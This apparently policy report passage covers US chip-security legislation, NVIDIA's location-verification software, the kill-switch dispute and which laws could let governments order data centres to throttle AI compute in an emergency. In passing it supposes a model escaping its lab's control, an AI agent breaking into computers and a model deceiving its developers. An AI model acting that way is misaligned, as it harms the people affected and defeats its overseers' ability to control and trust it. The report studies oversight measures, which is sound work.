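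In June, Huizenga offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defence bill. This version again softened some requirements. The March version had required exported chips to have a security mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version required one only to the extent that this was consistent with recommendations that Commerce would write. It also made reporting failed checks to officials optional rather than mandatory.

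| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, within one year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years, then annually for three |
| Workload verification | In the study | Not listed |
| Changing how illegally acquired chips work | In the study | Not listed |
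| Mechanisms that the study supports | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No mention | No instruction to require them |

A kill switch, in this dispute, is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip from a distance.

The June amendment allows several kinds of check. Inspectors can count the chips at their approved site. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad can certify that none are missing. A trusted server can also send a chip a message and time the reply. Commerce can accept other methods that show with "significant confidence" that a chip is still where it should be. A large American cloud company might therefore satisfy the rule for its foreign data centres without changing its chips.

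The timed message works because a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100\,t$$

kilometres away along the cable. A server in Singapore that got an answer within 10 milliseconds would know that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Nothing in this exchange affects how fast the chip runs.

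### What the kill-switch clause allows

Under its interpretation clause, the June amendment does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The amendment does not mention throttling, but the clause covers it too, because a throttle hinders a chip's capability.

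The clause stops short of a ban. It leaves Commerce's other export-control powers untouched, and the later study can still cover "any other method" that Commerce thinks would prevent unauthorised use. A future Commerce secretary could try to introduce a throttle by that route. Manufacturers would have a good argument against it, because the amendment defines its mechanisms mainly by whether they can show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, which a throttle can't do. Congress would also have specifically said that it was not asking for this type of control.

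The amendment also does not direct Commerce to apply its rules to any chip in the United States. This exclusion, in the same clause, may matter more in an AI emergency. If an American laboratory lost control of a model in an American data centre, none of the chips involved would need to have the mechanisms required by this law.

The timetable is also slow. If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to give Congress its first report by late July 2027 and proposed rules by late September. The first requirement would follow by the end of 2027. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to finish studying further mechanisms, and until the end of 2030 to require any of them.

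Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers had failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips not subject to such rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Lawmakers often attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By July 2026 the Senate was set to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*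 (Political Wire, 2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act therefore looked likely to pass, but the final text was still to come, and its wording on deadlines and kill switches could differ from the June version.

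The most prominent of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would not restrict how the chips work.

On the day Scott gave his approval, his committee questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's complaint that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check can't detect this because the chip is where it should be. If remote use becomes lawmakers' main concern, they may return to the idea of verifying what a chip is computing, which they dropped in 2026.

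### What Fleet Intelligence can do

On 30 November 2026, without waiting for legislation, NVIDIA announced that it "will require" neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips when US export officials carry out an audit. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

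The announcement came as Huang was preparing to face Congress (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, 2026). NVIDIA had an obvious interest in showing that it could deal with smuggling on its own.

In December 2025, NVIDIA described Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers install themselves. A small monitoring program, or agent, collects readings such as power use, utilisation and errors from each machine and sends them to a central dashboard. NVIDIA said that these readings were read-only and that the software could not change a GPU's configuration or operation, so an operator could not use it to set a clock limit or a power cap.

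In an emergency, an operator who had throttled a site through the management controllers could use the utilisation and power readings to look for servers that had missed the command. The readings would be less useful to an outsider, because the operator runs the machines that collect them.

The software has also gone from optional to compulsory for one group of customers within a year, without any new law. NVIDIA can set such conditions because neoclouds depend on it for chips. It could in principle use the same leverage to make customers agree to throttle their machines in an emergency, but the November announcement includes no such requirement.

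### The argument over kill switches

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's case against built-in controls in a blog post in August 2025. He argued that a kill switch or back door in a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that engineers should remove single points of failure rather than add them. He cited the failed Clipper chip of the 1990s and rejected the comparison with phone features that let owners locate or erase their devices remotely, because those features are optional software that the owner controls.

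The security argument is strong against a disabling function whose key an outsider holds. Anyone who stole that key could stop chips in hospitals and banks as well as in AI laboratories. A built-in throttle would carry less risk, because a thief could only slow those services. Reber's argument has little force against the controls operators already have. NVIDIA's server management commands let an administrator switch a machine off remotely, and the company evidently doesn't regard this as a back door, because the owner holds the password.

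NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, because foreign customers may avoid chips that another government could disable. The security argument may still be right, and independent designers of on-chip licences warn of many of the same dangers.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check cannot disable a chip. That is true of the timed message, and the June amendment partly puts this limit in writing. However, opponents have some reason to expect further demands. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent those without a proper export licence from starting up, the second of which is in effect an off-switch. The Senate bill of that month also went beyond location by including a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

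The Semiconductor Industry Association also doubted that the proposed mechanisms were practical, but Foster said that the technology for tracking was readily available and that NVIDIA had already built much of it into its chips. The spread of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster only on whether location checks can run on large numbers of GPUs. It doesn't show that the checks would work against smugglers who tried to fool them, and it is no evidence about a remote throttle, which would have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

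### China's reaction

China objected to remote control before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had made less powerful to meet US export rules. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and to claims that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. Reber published his post five days later, so he was responding to Chinese suspicions as well as American proposals.

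The regulator published no evidence of a back door when it summoned the company. But a buyer cannot easily prove that a complex foreign chip has no hidden functions, and the American bill gave Chinese officials a reason to ask about them.

In July 2026, the Senate was preparing to add the three bills to the defence bill. Chow quotes the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, as saying at the time that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains served no one's interest, and that the United States should stop "weaponising" trade and technology.

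China's reaction matters for any throttle meant to work worldwide. If the United States alone could slow exported chips, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to buy from domestic manufacturers such as Huawei, whose chips would not be subject to American commands. Each exported chip they replaced would reduce the throttle's coverage. The waiver in the June amendment reflects a similar worry, since it would let Commerce drop the rules if foreign chips not subject to them became common enough. Requiring several states to approve any change, as suggested for flexible guarantees, would address part of China's objection, but neither government has proposed such shared control.

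### Who could lawfully order a throttle

If a government can order data centre operators to slow AI systems, it doesn't need special chips to do so. Several existing laws apply to those operators or to the companies whose models they host. None of the laws described below mentions throttling, so an official would have to argue that a broader power covers it.

In the United States, the most direct legal control over data centres' consumption applies to electricity. Under Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, large new electricity users such as data centres must be able to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. However, a misbehaving model would not trigger this requirement, and a site could comply by running its own generators instead of slowing its chips.

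Federal export and sanctions laws require a foreign connection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That power might cover an American cloud company's service to a foreign customer, but it would be hard to apply if an American laboratory lost control of its own model at home. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access to chips, and NVIDIA says it is applying those rules worldwide. The company supports legislation that would explicitly authorize them, which suggests that their current legal basis may be open to challenge.

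In 2024, California came close to creating a more suitable legal power. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill required only the ability to do a full shutdown, but an operator with the equipment and procedures to comply could probably have throttled chips as well, because the same management controllers do both.

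Under the European Union's AI Act, if a general-purpose AI model poses a serious systemic risk, the European Commission can ask its provider to take measures to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Throttling might count as a measure to reduce risk, but the requests go to the model's provider, which may not run the chips. Under a separate EU cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, national authorities can give cloud and data-centre companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy a security incident. An AI agent breaking into computers would probably count as such an incident, but one that was only deceiving its developers might not.

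China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service. The country's Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities, with approval from the State Council (the cabinet), temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security or deal with a major public emergency. Those restrictions could cut a model off from the outside world, but they would not slow the chips running it.

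### An order to an operator and a command to a chip

Most of the kill-switch dispute is about commands that a manufacturer or government could send to a chip without its owner's agreement. If an order goes to the operator instead, the operator carries it out using the power caps and clock limits that data centres already have. Such an order adds no new function to the chip and creates no key for an outsider to steal, so Reber's objections hardly apply. However, it depends on the operator's cooperation.

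The choice also affects how quickly chips can be slowed. A prepared operator can slow a site's chips about 70 seconds after deciding to, but it could take days if officials first have to find a suitable law, draft an order and defend it in court. A law that set out in advance who can give the order, on what evidence and for how long would remove much of that delay. It could also limit abuse, for example by making each order lapse after 24 hours unless a judge renewed it.

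Ordering the manufacturer to slow its chips would be of little use in the first hours, because NVIDIA has no published way to slow a customer's data-centre GPUs remotely, and operators choose when to install new firmware.

An order to slow a particular model would also have to limit the model's own rate of work and cover every site where it runs, because halving a site's power or clock speeds does not reliably slow that model.
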